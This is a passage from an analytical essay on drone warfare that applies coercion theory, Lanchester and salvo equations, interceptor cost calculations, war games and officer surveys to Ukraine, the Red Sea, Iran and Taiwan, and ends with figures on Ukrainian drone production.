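Critics have questioned how he classified particular cases. Some see Serbia's withdrawal from Kosovo in 1999, after 78 days of NATO bombing, as a later success for air power, though the threat of a ground invasion may also have mattered. But a 2001 statistical study by Michael Horowitz, who later coined "precise mass", and Dan Reiter supported his main finding. It found that air power was more likely to coerce a target that was militarily vulnerable, and that the vulnerability of the target's civilians made no clear difference.

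The drone campaigns fit this pattern well. Russia's raids on heating and electricity are mostly punishment, and Ukraine has not accepted Russia's terms. Ukraine's refinery strikes mix punishment and denial, since fuel shortages annoy civilians and could eventually hamper the army. By early December 2026 they had not made Russia stop attacking. In the Black Sea, Ukraine practised denial. It made keeping Ukrainian ports closed too dangerous for Russian ships, rather than trying to frighten Russia into opening them.

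The Red Sea and Hormuz are harder to fit into Pape's theory. The Houthis and Iran did enough economic harm to make some of their victims change their behaviour, but these were mainly shipping companies, or governments with limited interests in the fight. Pape's theory is about governments giving up important goals, so these cases don't contradict it. They suggest that cheap drones are most useful for coercion when the victim can avoid the danger at a modest cost.

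Pape's findings may not hold for drone campaigns. Past bombing campaigns ended when the attacker ran out of aircraft, money or patience. Drones are cheap enough for an attacker to continue for years, so the damage could build up to a level that no earlier conventional campaign against a large country reached. That would happen only if Ukraine's defences and repair crews fell behind, and they have kept pace through four years of raids.

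### Can deep strikes replace a nuclear deterrent?

Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in the 1990s, so the idea of a substitute is attractive there. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's war is just beginning, next battlefield will be invisible* quotes Andrii Kovalenko, who heads the government's Center for Countering Disinformation, using Spiderweb to argue that "the future lies not in nuclear deterrence, but in the doctrine of AI deterrence". He meant cyberattacks as well as drones. *Reason* makes the broader claim that drones let weaker forces go "toe-to-toe with even nuclear superpowers".

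Ukraine can strike most of Russia's important refineries and many of its bases, and Russia has been unable to destroy the force that carries out these strikes. A future Russian government planning another invasion would have to expect years of damage from them.

These strikes do much less damage than a nuclear attack could. If refining adds $100 to the value of a tonne of oil, refining about 230,000 tonnes a day less than in 2024 would cost Russia roughly $8 billion a year, or around 6 per cent of the $150 billion or so that it spends on its armed forces. The full cost could be several times higher, because this estimate leaves out repairs, burnt fuel and closed ports. But Russia has already accepted hundreds of thousands of casualties for small pieces of territory, so losing some refineries probably won't deter it, whereas it would have to take the possible loss of Moscow to a nuclear attack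 very seriously.

Iran is a better test of whether long-range drones deter attack than Ukraine, which had hardly any when Russia invaded in 2022. In February 2026 Iran had thousands of drones as well as ballistic missiles, and its enemies had seen it use both the previous June, but they still attacked. Nobody has tried a comparable attack on North Korea, which has nuclear weapons, though its artillery within range of Seoul and its alliance with China may also deter attack.

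Drones may deter more effectively by denial than by punishment. An invader that expects its troops to die in a kill zone and its ships to sink may decide not to attack, even if its own cities are safe. Waltz called this defence, and it is less reliable than a nuclear deterrent because an invader can still hope to win.

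## Equations: numbers, salvos and cost

The wars since 2022 show that cheap weapons can wear down expensive ones. Military analysts have tried to work out when this should happen using a few simple equations, some of them more than a century old. Erik Davis, a US Army special operations colonel, brings several of them together in *Drones and the Changing Character of War* (2025). He argues that soldiers still have to gather in large numbers to take or hold ground, but that gathering where enemy drones can find them now gets them killed. He uses one set of equations for the assault and another for the time before and after it.

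### Lanchester's square law

The equations for the assault come from *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916) by Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer. He pointed out that a man with a sword fights roughly one opponent at a time, so extra men have to wait behind the line. Men with rifles can all shoot at once, and several can aim at the same enemy.

Suppose a Blue force has B fighters left and a Red force has R. If each Red fighter knocks out r Blue fighters a minute, and each Blue fighter knocks out b Red ones, then:

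dB/dt = −rR

dR/dt = −bB

Dividing the first equation by the second gives bB dB = rR dR, so bB² − rR² stays constant throughout the fight. Blue wins a fight to the finish if bB² is larger than rR².

If 200 Blue fighters meet 100 Red ones who are each four times as effective, Blue's strength is 1 × 200², or 40,000, and Red's is 4 × 100², also 40,000, so the two sides are even. Numbers are squared because doubling Blue's fighters doubles its fire and also halves the share of Red's fire that falls on each Blue fighter. For the same reason, splitting a force weakens it. Lanchester calculated that 1,000 men who met two equally good forces of 500, one after the other, would destroy both and lose only 293.

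The square law favours cheaper weapons. If two countries spend the same amount and one buys a weapon at ten times the price, it gets a tenth as many, and each has to be 100 times as effective to match the other side. History Guild's *Frederick Lanchester and why quantity has a quality all of its own* discusses a RAND Corporation analysis in which the American F-22 fighter has a 27-to-1 advantage in quality. By the square law, an enemy with just over five times as many aircraft (√27 ≈ 5.2) would be evenly matched.

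The square law is a weaker argument for cheap drones than it looks, because most drones don't meet its conditions. A force's strength grows with the square of its numbers only if the survivors keep shooting. An FPV drone attacks once, so 200 drones do about twice the damage of 100. The law would fit better if reusable armed drones fought one another in the air.

The square law also requires each side to aim at individual enemies. Lanchester noted that when troops fire at an area instead, a side's strength grows only in proportion to its numbers. In his example, 100 machine-gunners, each worth 16 riflemen, face 1,200 riflemen. At long range, where both sides fire at an area, the machine-gunners win. If the riflemen get close enough to aim, they win even after losing half their men, because 600² is 360,000 and 16 × 100² is 160,000. Drone crews in cellars have an advantage similar to that of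 the distant machine-gunners, because an enemy who knows only which village they are in can't concentrate his fire on them.

### Hughes's salvo equation

Missiles and drones arrive in bursts, and the target can shoot some of them down. Hughes (1992), in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*, wrote a model for this kind of fighting. Wayne Hughes, a retired US Navy captain who taught at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, wanted to know how a navy should divide its money between hitting power, defences and ships that can survive damage. His equations have since become a standard way to analyse cruise missile combat, according to the Center for Maritime Strategy. In words, the main one is:

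ships put out of action = (accurate shots − shots the defenders stop) ÷ hits needed to disable one ship

Suppose 60 drones attack five ships, and each ship can stop ten. The ships stop 50 and the other ten hit. If two hits disable a ship, all five are out of action. If each ship can stop twelve, none is damaged.

| Drones attacking | Drones each ship can stop | Hits | Ships out of action |
|---|---|---|---|
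| 60 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 11 | 5 | 2 or 3 |
| 60 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 70 | 12 | 10 | 5 |

Near the threshold, a small change in either force decides whether the fleet survives. The defenders can save the fleet by improving each ship's defences by a fifth, but the attacker can cancel that improvement by adding ten drones.

Either side can also move the threshold without buying anything. If the attacker sends the 60 drones in two waves of 30, the ships stop both waves, provided they have enough ammunition. Hughes multiplies the attacker's shots by a number between 0 and 1 for the quality of its scouting. At 0.8, 48 of the 60 drones are on target and none gets through. He scales the defence in the same way for the crews' alertness. If surprise halves the number of drones the crews can stop, 35 of the 60 hit, more than enough to disable every ship.

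The threshold is sharper in the equation than it would be at sea, because Hughes assumes that the defence stops every shot until it reaches its limit, after which every accurate shot hits. Real defences miss some shots before they reach that limit. If five ships each try to stop twelve drones and succeed nine times in ten, six drones still get through and disable about three ships. Fewer ships are also disabled if the drones carry smaller warheads. If it takes ten hits to disable a ship, the ten hits in the first example disable one ship instead of five.

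Later work has found similar thresholds when swarms fight each other. Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*, simulated one swarm attacking a valuable target while a second swarm flew out to intercept it. They varied the number of drones and the range and firing rate of their weapons, and found that they could combine these into a single "effective swarm size". Swarms succeeded above a certain effective size and failed below it. The formulas were simple, but the researchers say nobody could have guessed them beforehand, so a commander's intuition about how many drones are enough may be badly wrong.

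Davis thinks that Lanchester's law applies once an attacker has suppressed the enemy's drones and can mass for an assault. Everywhere else within reach of drones, he follows Hughes and recommends dispersion. That advice fits the thinly held front in Ukraine, but the front can be explained without the salvo equation. Ships shoot down incoming missiles, while infantry usually can't stop many drones and spread out to limit how many people each drone can kill.

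### One Javelin or 130 drones

The best-known calculation in Davis's article compares FPV drones with the Javelin, a shoulder-fired American anti-tank missile. For the price of one Javelin, an army can build more than 130 FPV drones. Even if only one drone in ten succeeds, he writes, the drones have 13 times the effect for the same money.

One in ten is a reasonable guess for armoured vehicles, given that most FPV drones miss and most hits don't destroy a vehicle. The drones also have advantages that the price doesn't reflect. By Davis's figures, they have more than four times the Javelin's range, and a soldier can carry at least twice as many of them. The dust and heat from a Javelin launch show the enemy where the soldier is, whereas a drone pilot can stay under cover.

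But the calculation leaves out the pilot's time. A pilot may need half an hour for one flight, so 130 flights take 65 hours, or five hours for each success. If a tank attack lasts an hour, one crew can fly two drones in that time and has about a one-in-five chance of destroying anything. The army would need five crews flying continuously to expect one success. It could have thousands of drones and still lose the position for lack of pilots. Software that flies the drone would help most when pilots are scarce, even if it made each drone several times as expensive.

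The crews also need someone to find the target, usually with a reconnaissance drone that costs much more than an FPV. Jamming can make many drones fail at once, and in fog they may not fly at all. Davis discusses these problems elsewhere, and says that more drones currently require more people, but he leaves them out of the calculation. If they raised the cost of each flight from $500 to $2,000, the advantage over the Javelin would fall from a factor of 13 to about three. That is still a good reason to buy drones, but also a reason to keep some Javelins for bad weather and sudden attacks.

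Davis also imagines a tank driving towards a single pilot, who can attack it six times before it gets close enough to shoot back. If one attack in ten succeeds, the chance that at least one of the six works is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47 per cent, so the tank would have a 53 per cent chance of surviving the approach. A second pilot would reduce that to 28 per cent.

Some comparisons leave out even more. The Ukrainian entrepreneur Azhnyuk, in an interview with Noah Smith that Asia Times republished, compared a $500 drone with a German tank that costs perhaps $5 million. He quoted a drone manufacturer as saying that one day of his factory's output could destroy a year's production of those tanks. The prices are probably about right, but a tank's owner doesn't have to send tanks into the drones' range one at a time, and an army that needs a gun protected by armour can't get one by buying 10,000 quadcopters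 for the same money.

### When a costly interceptor is worth firing

Defenders often seem to spend far more than attackers. Delo.ua's *До 50 разів дешевше за "Шахед"* gives the price of a Patriot interceptor as about $4 million. Against a Shahed that costs $20,000 to $50,000, the cost-exchange ratio (the defender's spending divided by the attacker's) is between 80 and 200.

A defender deciding whether to fire should compare the interceptor's price with the damage it is likely to prevent, and not rely on the cost ratio alone. If a drone is about to do $50 million of damage to a warship, a $2 million missile with a 90 per cent chance of stopping it prevents $45 million of damage on average. Firing the same missile at a drone that would hit an empty field wastes $2 million. The drone's price doesn't change either calculation, though it does affect how many more drones will follow.

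Interceptors are also often scarcer than money. Suppose a battery has 20 interceptors. Twenty drones arrive today, each able to do $1 million of damage, and ten ballistic missiles will arrive tomorrow, each able to do $50 million. Stopping a ballistic missile takes two interceptors. If the crew uses all 20 on the drones, it saves $20 million today and loses $500 million tomorrow. Each interceptor is worth $25 million to the defenders, whatever they paid for it, so they should let most of the drones through. American forces made a choice of this kind during the war with Iran. If a factory could deliver 20 more interceptors overnight, only the purchase price would matter.

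Davis's figures for the Red Sea illustrate this, although he uses them to make a point about price. He contrasts the American SM-3 interceptor, at more than $15 million, with Houthi drones at $2,000 to $20,000, so the interceptor costs more than 750 times as much as even the most expensive drone. But the SM-3 is meant for ballistic missiles above the atmosphere, and nobody would fire one at a propeller drone. He also cites a claim that the navy once fired a year's production of SM-3s in an hour. Using up missiles that quickly is a more serious problem than their price, because a rich country can find another billion dollars much faster than it can build another year's worth of missiles. By his account, the United States spent $5 billion in a year fighting the Houthis, which is well under 1 per cent of its defence budget.

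Cheaper interceptors change both the cost of defence and the number of interceptors a defender can stock. Livingstone (2026) reports in *These are Ukraine's $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy* that the United States and its allies used up billions of dollars' worth of missiles in three days and then asked Ukraine for help. If one $1,000 interceptor in four succeeds, stopping a drone takes four on average and costs $4,000. Against a Shahed, the cost-exchange ratio is then 0.08 to 0.2, so the attacker spends more than the defender. Radars and crews also cost the defender money, but they would have to cost a great deal to reverse this result.

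Attackers can respond with faster drones. Stopping one of Russia's jet-powered Shaheds costs between $2,000 and $4 million, depending on what the defenders fire at it (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save $25,000*). The low figure suggests that interceptor drones can still sometimes stop them. The United States has also tested several interceptor drones, including Bumblebee, Perseus and Merops (StrategyPage, 2026, *Air Defense*). Every drone that a cheap interceptor stops leaves a Patriot available for use against a ballistic missile. Officials hoped to be using cheaper alternatives to the Patriot against ballistic missiles by the end of 2026 (Livingstone, 2026, *The arms race for cheaper anti-ballistic weapons is underway*).

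Lasers would cost almost nothing per shot, since they use only electricity, but Azhnyuk doubts they will help much. He describes a laser that costs about $3 million, has a range of perhaps two kilometres and needs three seconds to destroy an FPV drone. He says an attacker could buy 6,000 drones for the same money.

A drone flying at 160 kilometres an hour takes 45 seconds to cover two kilometres, time for the laser to destroy 15 drones if it never missed and switched targets instantly. An attacker could beat it with 16 drones, costing $8,000 in total, if they all arrived together. But the laser could destroy all 6,000 drones if they came in separate groups of 15. Azhnyuk's comparison ignores the laser's ability to fire again, as well as the shortage of pilots. Davis has other doubts about lasers, which have been "a couple years away" for more than a decade and need so much power that for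 now they are practical only on ships and at fixed sites.

### What happens when both sides buy more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* that whether the attacker or the defender has the advantage can depend on how much both sides have spent. More investment on both sides may help the attacker at first and the defender later. Much of the debate about drones treats the advantage as fixed.

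Their model of an invasion has ten points where an attacker might strike. The defender doesn't know which it will choose, so it spreads its force evenly. The attacker concentrates, but no side can usefully put more than one unit of force at any point, and the attacker loses two units for every unit of defenders it has to overcome. Their formula gives these results when the two sides are equal:

| Total force on each side | Defenders at each point | Points attacked | Force that breaks through |
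|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0 |

While forces are small, the attacker can exploit gaps in the line, and larger forces let it exploit more of them. But once forces grow large enough for the defender to cover every point properly, the attacker can't concentrate any further, and the defender's advantage in each local fight decides the outcome.

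Missile defence doesn't follow this pattern. Garfinkel and Dafoe use a standard formula in which A missiles attack, D interceptors defend, each interceptor has a probability P of stopping its target, and each missile that survives has a probability Q of hitting:

expected hits = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

If both sides have 100 missiles, P is 0.8 and Q is 1, then 20 missiles hit. If both have 1,000, then 200 hit, ten times as many, even though the defence is just as efficient. The defender could reverse this only by filling the sky with so many missiles that nothing could pass, but they would probably get in one another's way first.

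Defending drones might manage it, because they can hover over a target, coordinate, and attack one intruder after another. Garfinkel and Dafoe call it "plausible but far from certain" that defence against swarms will eventually benefit from growth on both sides. They wrote when armed swarms were still speculative, and they note that the argument matters less if guns or other weapons do most of the defending.

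The war in Ukraine seems to fit both patterns. On the ground, both armies went from thousands of drones to millions, and the front became harder to break through, as the invasion model predicts for high levels of investment. In the long-range campaign, Russia and Ukraine both launch far more drones than before, and the defenders stop a large share of them, so more can get through even when the defence is no worse. A 700-mile front is easier to cover than every refinery and power station in a country. The comparison is loose because the weapons also improved as their numbers grew.

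### The same equations with nuclear warheads

In the salvo equation, nuclear weapons lower the number of hits a target can survive. Hughes explains that navies lost interest in armour after 1945 because they expected "one ship sunk with every hit". One nuclear hit would also destroy a city, so its defenders can't save interceptors by letting the less dangerous weapons through, as they can with drones.

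The rule for firing interceptors also leads to a very different result for nuclear warheads. If a warhead would do $100 billion of damage, an interceptor with only a one-in-1,000 chance of stopping it is worth firing if it costs less than $100 million. Price is therefore almost never a reason to hold fire, even though the defence as a whole would still fail.

Defending against nuclear missiles is expensive too. *Space-based Missile Defense* (2026) examines a proposal by the consulting firm Booz Allen for 2,000 interceptors in orbit at an initial cost of $25 billion. The satellites would last only four or five years, so the whole set would need replacing three or four times in 20 years at about $20 billion each time, for a total of $85 billion to $105 billion. Most of the interceptors would be over the wrong part of the Earth when an enemy launched its missiles. For $100 billion, a country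 could buy 100 million interceptor drones at $1,000 each.

### How well the models have done

Hughes reports a broad consensus among analysts that Lanchester's law doesn't match data on land battles from either exercises or history. Defenders use terrain and prepared positions, and fire often wins by pinning people down without killing them. He thinks the law works better at sea, where there is nothing to hide behind.

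*The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) compares the square law with records of the battles of Kursk and Iwo Jima. For German forces early in the battle of Kursk, the law was off by about 7 per cent and the paper's more elaborate version by no more than 0.5 per cent. A model that closely fits the records of a past battle could not necessarily have predicted it. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) reports that analysts have also applied Lanchester's equations to the war in Ukraine. It criticises the equations for always producing the same result from the same starting numbers, when real battles are often unpredictable.

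T. R. Beall tested simple naval models against historical battles in a 1990 thesis that Hughes summarises. The models reproduced the battles well, but only when Beall put in facts that nobody knew before the fighting, such as which ships fired, when they started, how they divided their targets and how often they hit, which was often less than expected. Hughes writes that without those facts, even a far more detailed model has no predictive power.

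Other checks compare one model with another. Armstrong, an operations researcher at Brock University in Canada, tested a version of the salvo equation that includes chance against computer simulations of 486 scenarios. The results generally matched, but less closely when the missiles tended to succeed or fail together. That is a concern for drones because a new jammer or a software fault can stop a whole batch at once. Clark and colleagues say their swarm formulas describe their simulations and still need checking against real drones. Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate their invasion model with the Normandy landings but don't test it statistically.

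Ukraine's nightly raid counts could test the salvo equation better. If air defences have a fixed capacity, the share of drones they stop should fall sharply on the nights with the largest raids. If each drone instead has a fixed chance of getting through, the share should stay about the same. But Russia also changes its routes and mix of drones from night to night, so researchers would have to separate the effect of numbers from that of better planning.

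## Exercises, war games and surveys of officers

The salvo equation includes a number for how alert the defenders are, which somebody has to guess. Exercises and war games have people play the defenders instead. In an exercise, troops move over real ground and umpires decide who would have died, while in a war game, players make decisions around a table. Both can cover situations that have not yet occurred in war, such as a NATO brigade attacking through a drone kill zone. Their weakness is that the designers decide beforehand what each weapon can do.

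### Exercise Hedgehog 2025

In May 2025 more than 16,000 troops from 12 NATO countries trained in Estonia alongside Ukrainian drone specialists, some of them temporarily away from the front. In one scenario, a battle group of several thousand troops, including British and Estonian units, tried to attack. A team of about ten Ukrainians, playing part of the enemy force, mock-destroyed 17 armoured vehicles and made 30 "strikes" on other targets in about half a day. These figures come from a February 2026 news story that Noah Smith quotes in Asia Times.

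A participant on the enemy side recalled NATO troops walking around without disguise, pitching tents and parking armoured vehicles in the open. Aivar Hanniotti, an expert on uncrewed systems, said that the enemy forces as a whole eliminated two battalions in a day and that the NATO side never found the enemy's drone teams.

Smith quotes nothing about how the umpires scored an attack or whether the battle group had jammers and interceptor drones. Smith also quotes no reply from the British or Estonian units, so it is unclear whether they dispute the result.

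The scoring matters because most real FPV drones miss. RUSI's estimate for early 2025 implies a success rate of 20 to 40 per cent, at which 47 hits would have taken roughly 120 to 235 flights. If each flight took half an hour, that would have kept five to ten pilots flying without a break for twelve hours. A team of ten could barely have managed that, and most hits on armoured vehicles would not have destroyed them. Unless the team was also directing artillery or using larger drones, a real battle would probably have gone more slowly.

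The exercise is better evidence that these troops had not learned to hide than it is for Smith's claim that NATO's armies are obsolete. Not knowing how to hide is a serious failing, but training can correct it much faster than a country can rebuild its army around drones. The exercise doesn't show whether a well-hidden, dispersed force could have advanced, which is the harder problem in Ukraine. Sending the same troops against the same Ukrainians after a month of training would have been more informative.

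### War games over Taiwan

A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would be a very different war from the one in Ukraine. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, three times the range of an FPV drone. The American bases on Okinawa and Guam are roughly 600 and 2,700 kilometres from the island.

The outcome without drones is also hard to predict. In a 2023 think-tank war game, China usually failed to take Taiwan, but the fighting caused tens of thousands of casualties, and the American side's success was a "pyrrhic victory" (Wang, in *China unlikely to seize Taiwan in invasion*). In every game that CNAS ran for NBC News in 2022, China seized at least some Taiwanese territory.

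In a 2020 US Air Force war game, small networked drones contributed heavily to defeating an invasion of Taiwan, according to The War Zone's *Massive Drone Swarm Over Strait Decisive In Taiwan Conflict Wargames*. Most of the drones carried sensors, though some could attack small ships. David Ochmanek, a former Pentagon official at the RAND Corporation, describes a similar plan with 1,000 drones over Taiwan and the strait. These drones would be fast and would look like F-35 fighters on Chinese radar. They would locate targets for the real fighters, so pilots could keep their own radars off. China might also use up its expensive missiles on the drones.

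In RAND's design, neighbouring drones are at most ten kilometres apart. At that spacing, a square grid of 1,000 drones covers 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the combined area of Taiwan and the strait. The grid would use all 1,000 drones, so every 100 that China shot down would leave gaps totalling 10,000 square kilometres until replacements arrived.

The 2020 victory was also "pyrrhic", according to later reports. Ochmanek said nobody had solved the problem of Chinese missiles hitting American air bases. He recalled that the adjudicators of one Air Force game were sceptical of "all the magic we were invoking" for the drones. RAND studied whether jamming would break the drones' radio links and concluded that it would not. But the swarm was hypothetical, so the game shows how useful such drones would be if they worked.

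CNAS's *Swarms over the Strait* (2024) was less encouraging for the United States, concluding that China was better placed to benefit from drones because it already had a large and varied fleet of relatively cheap ones. Its researchers studied recent wars and held a tabletop exercise to develop ways of using drones, rather than to predict a winner. American drones would need long range and endurance, which would make them more expensive than most of those used in Ukraine. CNAS recommended buying simple autonomous drones that could overwhelm the air defences of Chinese ships. It also suggested storing shorter-range drones on Taiwan, since delivering them after fighting began would be very risky. It did not expect drones alone to win the war.

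Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Indo-Pacific, wants to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" to give other forces a month to arrive. Stacie Pettyjohn and Molly Campbell of CNAS argue in War on the Rocks that Taiwan is better placed than the United States to do this because it can use cheap, short-range drones. In the outermost of their plan's four layers, 25 to 50 miles from the coast, one-way drones, drone boats, underwater drones and decoys would attack the invasion fleet together with anti-ship missiles, according to California Insider's *Taiwan Should Adopt Hellscape Drone Strategy to Deter China's Invasion*. The plan is a proposal that still has to be tested in a war game.

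In November 2025, former American military and intelligence officials, scholars and industry experts played a two-day war game for the Atlantic Council, a think tank (Garlauskas, 2026, *Aquatic Tiger*). The game featured underwater drones with a range of more than 1,000 kilometres. Software controlled the drones because they could rarely communicate while submerged.

The drones' value depended on where they fought. In the shallow, narrow Taiwan Strait, the control team judged that China could destroy them faster than replacements could arrive. In the Luzon Strait, south of Taiwan, they swarmed and sank Chinese ships trying to get through. They saw little use in the South China Sea. Garlauskas concludes that such drones would be useful only in large numbers and alongside other forces, and would not be decisive. The leader of the Chinese team thought they could affect how China carried out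 an attack but would not deter one, because the decision to attack would be political.

In Aquatic Tiger, the drones increased China's losses but did not end its blockade. In the Air Force game, they may have changed the outcome. None of these accounts describes two games that were identical except for the drones, so it is impossible to separate the drones' effect from that of the scenario, players and adjudicators.

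### When nobody is on board

Aquatic Tiger also touched on which conflicts governments are willing to enter. The American team used drones at the northern end of the strait because it did not want to risk its few attack submarines there. If it had owned only submarines, it might have left that area to China.

Nuclear weapons made leaders cautious, but drones could make force easier to use because they put no crew at risk. Drones could also keep clashes small, since a government that has lost only a machine has less reason to retaliate.

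Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT and a US Air Force reserve officer, tested the second possibility by running the same war game with a drone and with a crewed aircraft. He held the games at MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Harvard in autumn 2017 (Lin-Greenberg, 2019, *Game of Drones*). He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams, each playing a planning cell at an American air operations centre. In the scenario, a fictional country, Katunia, had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of a US ally. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and the other three that it was an MC-12 whose crew of four had died. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response.

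*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) reports that all three teams that lost a crewed aircraft recommended military strikes, while none of the four that lost a drone did. Two of the three also sent troops into the fictional country of Katunia to recover the crew's bodies. The drone teams preferred diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts or a show of force. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one officer said. Still, several players worried that doing nothing would invite more attacks, and one team threatened to use force next time.

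Seven teams is a small sample, and Lin-Greenberg does not claim statistical significance. Still, chance alone is an unlikely explanation. If three of the seven teams would have chosen strikes regardless of which aircraft they lost, the probability that they would be exactly the three with the crewed aircraft is 1 in 35. A more serious problem is that the two versions differed in two ways, because one aircraft had a crew and the crew died.

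A follow-up survey of 158 American officers described a similar incident and varied whether the pilot had died, survived and been captured, or been rescued. The officers chose from five responses, ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they wanted a stronger response to the loss of a crewed aircraft than to the loss of a drone, even when the pilot survived.

Governments have sometimes behaved the same way. When Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In 2019 Iran shot down an American drone worth $130 million. Donald Trump pointed out that nobody had been on board, and the United States responded with a cyberattack.

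### More clashes, but smaller ones

Restraint after losing a drone doesn't necessarily make conflict rarer, because governments may send more drones and their rivals may shoot down more of them. CNAS's *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* covers the decisions to send an aircraft, to shoot one down and to respond to a loss. In 2016 its researchers asked 259 members of the American public, 263 members of the Indian public and 656 people with more expertise about a territorial dispute. Half of each group read about drones and half about crewed aircraft. The figures below are for the American public.

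| Action | Support if it involves a drone | Support if it involves a crewed aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Send one's own aircraft into disputed territory, with a 50% chance of losing it | 52% | About 42% |
| Shoot down the other side's aircraft | 72% | 45% |
| Retaliate after losing one's own aircraft | 23% | 64% |

AFCEA, a military communications association, reports somewhat different percentages for the survey, possibly from another group of respondents. Its gap on sending aircraft is much larger, at almost 70 per cent against 38 per cent, but its gap on retaliation is nearly the same.

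As a very rough illustration, these levels of support can be treated as the probabilities that governments would act. In each dispute, the chance that one side would send a drone and the other would decide to shoot it down would then be 37 per cent (0.52 × 0.72), against 19 per cent for a crewed aircraft. The chance that the first side would also retaliate would be 9 per cent for a drone and 12 per cent for a crewed aircraft. If drones were so cheap that governments sent them on 40 per cent more occasions, the number of reprisals would be about the same. If governments sent them more often than that, drones would lead to more reprisals in total, even though each shootdown would be less likely to provoke one.

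The survey's other groups are a reason for caution. Indians were more willing than Americans to retaliate for a lost drone, and their answers showed no statistically significant difference between drones and crewed aircraft. India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons and fought each other partly with drones in 2025, so their reactions may matter more than those of Americans. Respondents who had served in the military were also more willing to retaliate for a drone, which suggests that the general public's answers may understate officers' willingness to do so.

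Lin-Greenberg later combined his games and surveys with historical cases in a book, *The Remote Revolution*. According to MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, he thinks drones are revolutionary in crises short of war, because leaders use force where they would not have risked a pilot. He does not think they prevent war. Leaders who see drones as cheap may be tempted into more confrontations, some of which could still get out of control.

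### Whether a cheap threat is credible

Many theorists hold that a threat is more believable when making it requires sacrifice or risk. Sending thousands of soldiers to a border shows that a government is serious, while sending a drone risks very little. Zegart (2014) disagreed, arguing that the low cost of drones could make them a better means of coercion than "boots on the ground".

Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford, surveyed 259 experienced foreign officers studying at the US National Defense University and the Naval War College between 2015 and 2017. The results suggested that costly signals are less credible than theorists had assumed, according to Stanford University's *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds*. Zegart argues that because modern wars are long, an enemy wants to know whether a country can keep fighting, not just whether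 it will start. A country that loses only machines can carry on for years. Drones can also make punishment more certain, because they can find and hit particular people or things.

The punishment in a nuclear threat over a modest dispute is enormous but unlikely to be carried out, while the punishment from Zegart's drones is likely but far smaller. Raising the probability of punishment from one in ten to certainty multiplies the expected loss by ten, which can't offset a punishment thousands of times smaller. Her argument therefore works best for limited demands, such as making a weak state stop supporting a militia.

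Her survey measured what officers said about threats, not whether governments gave in to them. Her argument also applies mainly when only one side has armed drones, and cheap drones are making that less common. Coercion can fail even against opponents without comparable drones. Grieco and Hutto, quoted in Atlantic Council's *Grieco in International Politics* (2021), argue that armed drones are poor tools for coercing terrorists. The drones inflict heavy losses, but they make it hard to communicate a clear threat or to promise restraint if the target complies.

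### From lost Predators to mass attacks

Most of these experiments took place before armies used FPV drones in large numbers, and they concern large drones that return to base. Lin-Greenberg's result about losses probably applies even more strongly to cheap drones, because officers who will not go to war over the loss of a $4 million Predator are very unlikely to do so over a $500 quadcopter they expected to lose.

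Uncrewed weapons can still escalate a crisis when they kill people. Lin-Greenberg's game did not test this, because its drone was unarmed and Katunia was the attacker. In Aquatic Tiger, the Chinese team destroyed American drones without hesitation, but the crisis grew much worse after a Chinese frigate exploded, apparently hit by a torpedo or an underwater drone. The Chinese players assumed that the United States was involved and went from a quarantine of Taiwan to a full blockade and strikes on American bases. The attacking weapon's lack of a crew did not calm them, and uncertainty about who had sent it may have made things worse.

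One scripted game isn't enough to show how common that reaction would be, but researchers could test this with Lin-Greenberg's method. They would tell every team that an attack had killed 50 of its soldiers. Some teams would be told that crewed bombers had carried it out, others that remote pilots had, and the rest that software had chosen the targets and the enemy was calling the deaths a mistake.

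## Production and ownership: who gains power

Cheap drones seem to be narrowing the gap between strong and weak states in some ways and widening it in others. Nearly everyone can afford them, so armed groups and small states can now carry out precise air strikes. But the country with the most factories can make the most drones, and China, which makes most of the parts, would probably gain most in a long war between large states.

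### How many drones each country makes

In Ukraine, seven companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022, and more than 500 made 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025, according to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army. The study calls this a 900 per cent increase, but it is 900-fold. Azhnyuk puts 2025 output at 4 million, while ASIS International's *Global Peacefulness Deteriorates* reports an estimate of up to 5 million.

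Ukraine's state procurement agency supplied 2.4 million FPV drones in a year, far fewer than the production figures. *No Monopoly Left* (Goxho, 2026) gives the same rate, 200,000 a month, for deliveries to Ukrainian forces. Brigades and charities also buy drones, so the production figures could still be right, but some of them may describe what factories could make with enough funding.

The figures for 2026 are also uncertain. In early June a defence ministry official said that four million drones a year was far too few and that Ukraine could make 20 million with its allies' help (Korshak 2026, *Ukrainian Military Calls on NATO Allies to Help Build Record 20 Million*). Later that month Zelensky said Ukraine would reach a total of 10 million by the end of the year (Костенко 2026, *Цьогоріч Україна виготовить близько 10 млн дронів, але можемо подвоїти цю кількість*). By mid-July he was describing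 10 million as current annual output and 20 million as the target (Struck-Feshchenko 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). The 10 million figure is therefore probably a rate or a target, not a count of finished drones.

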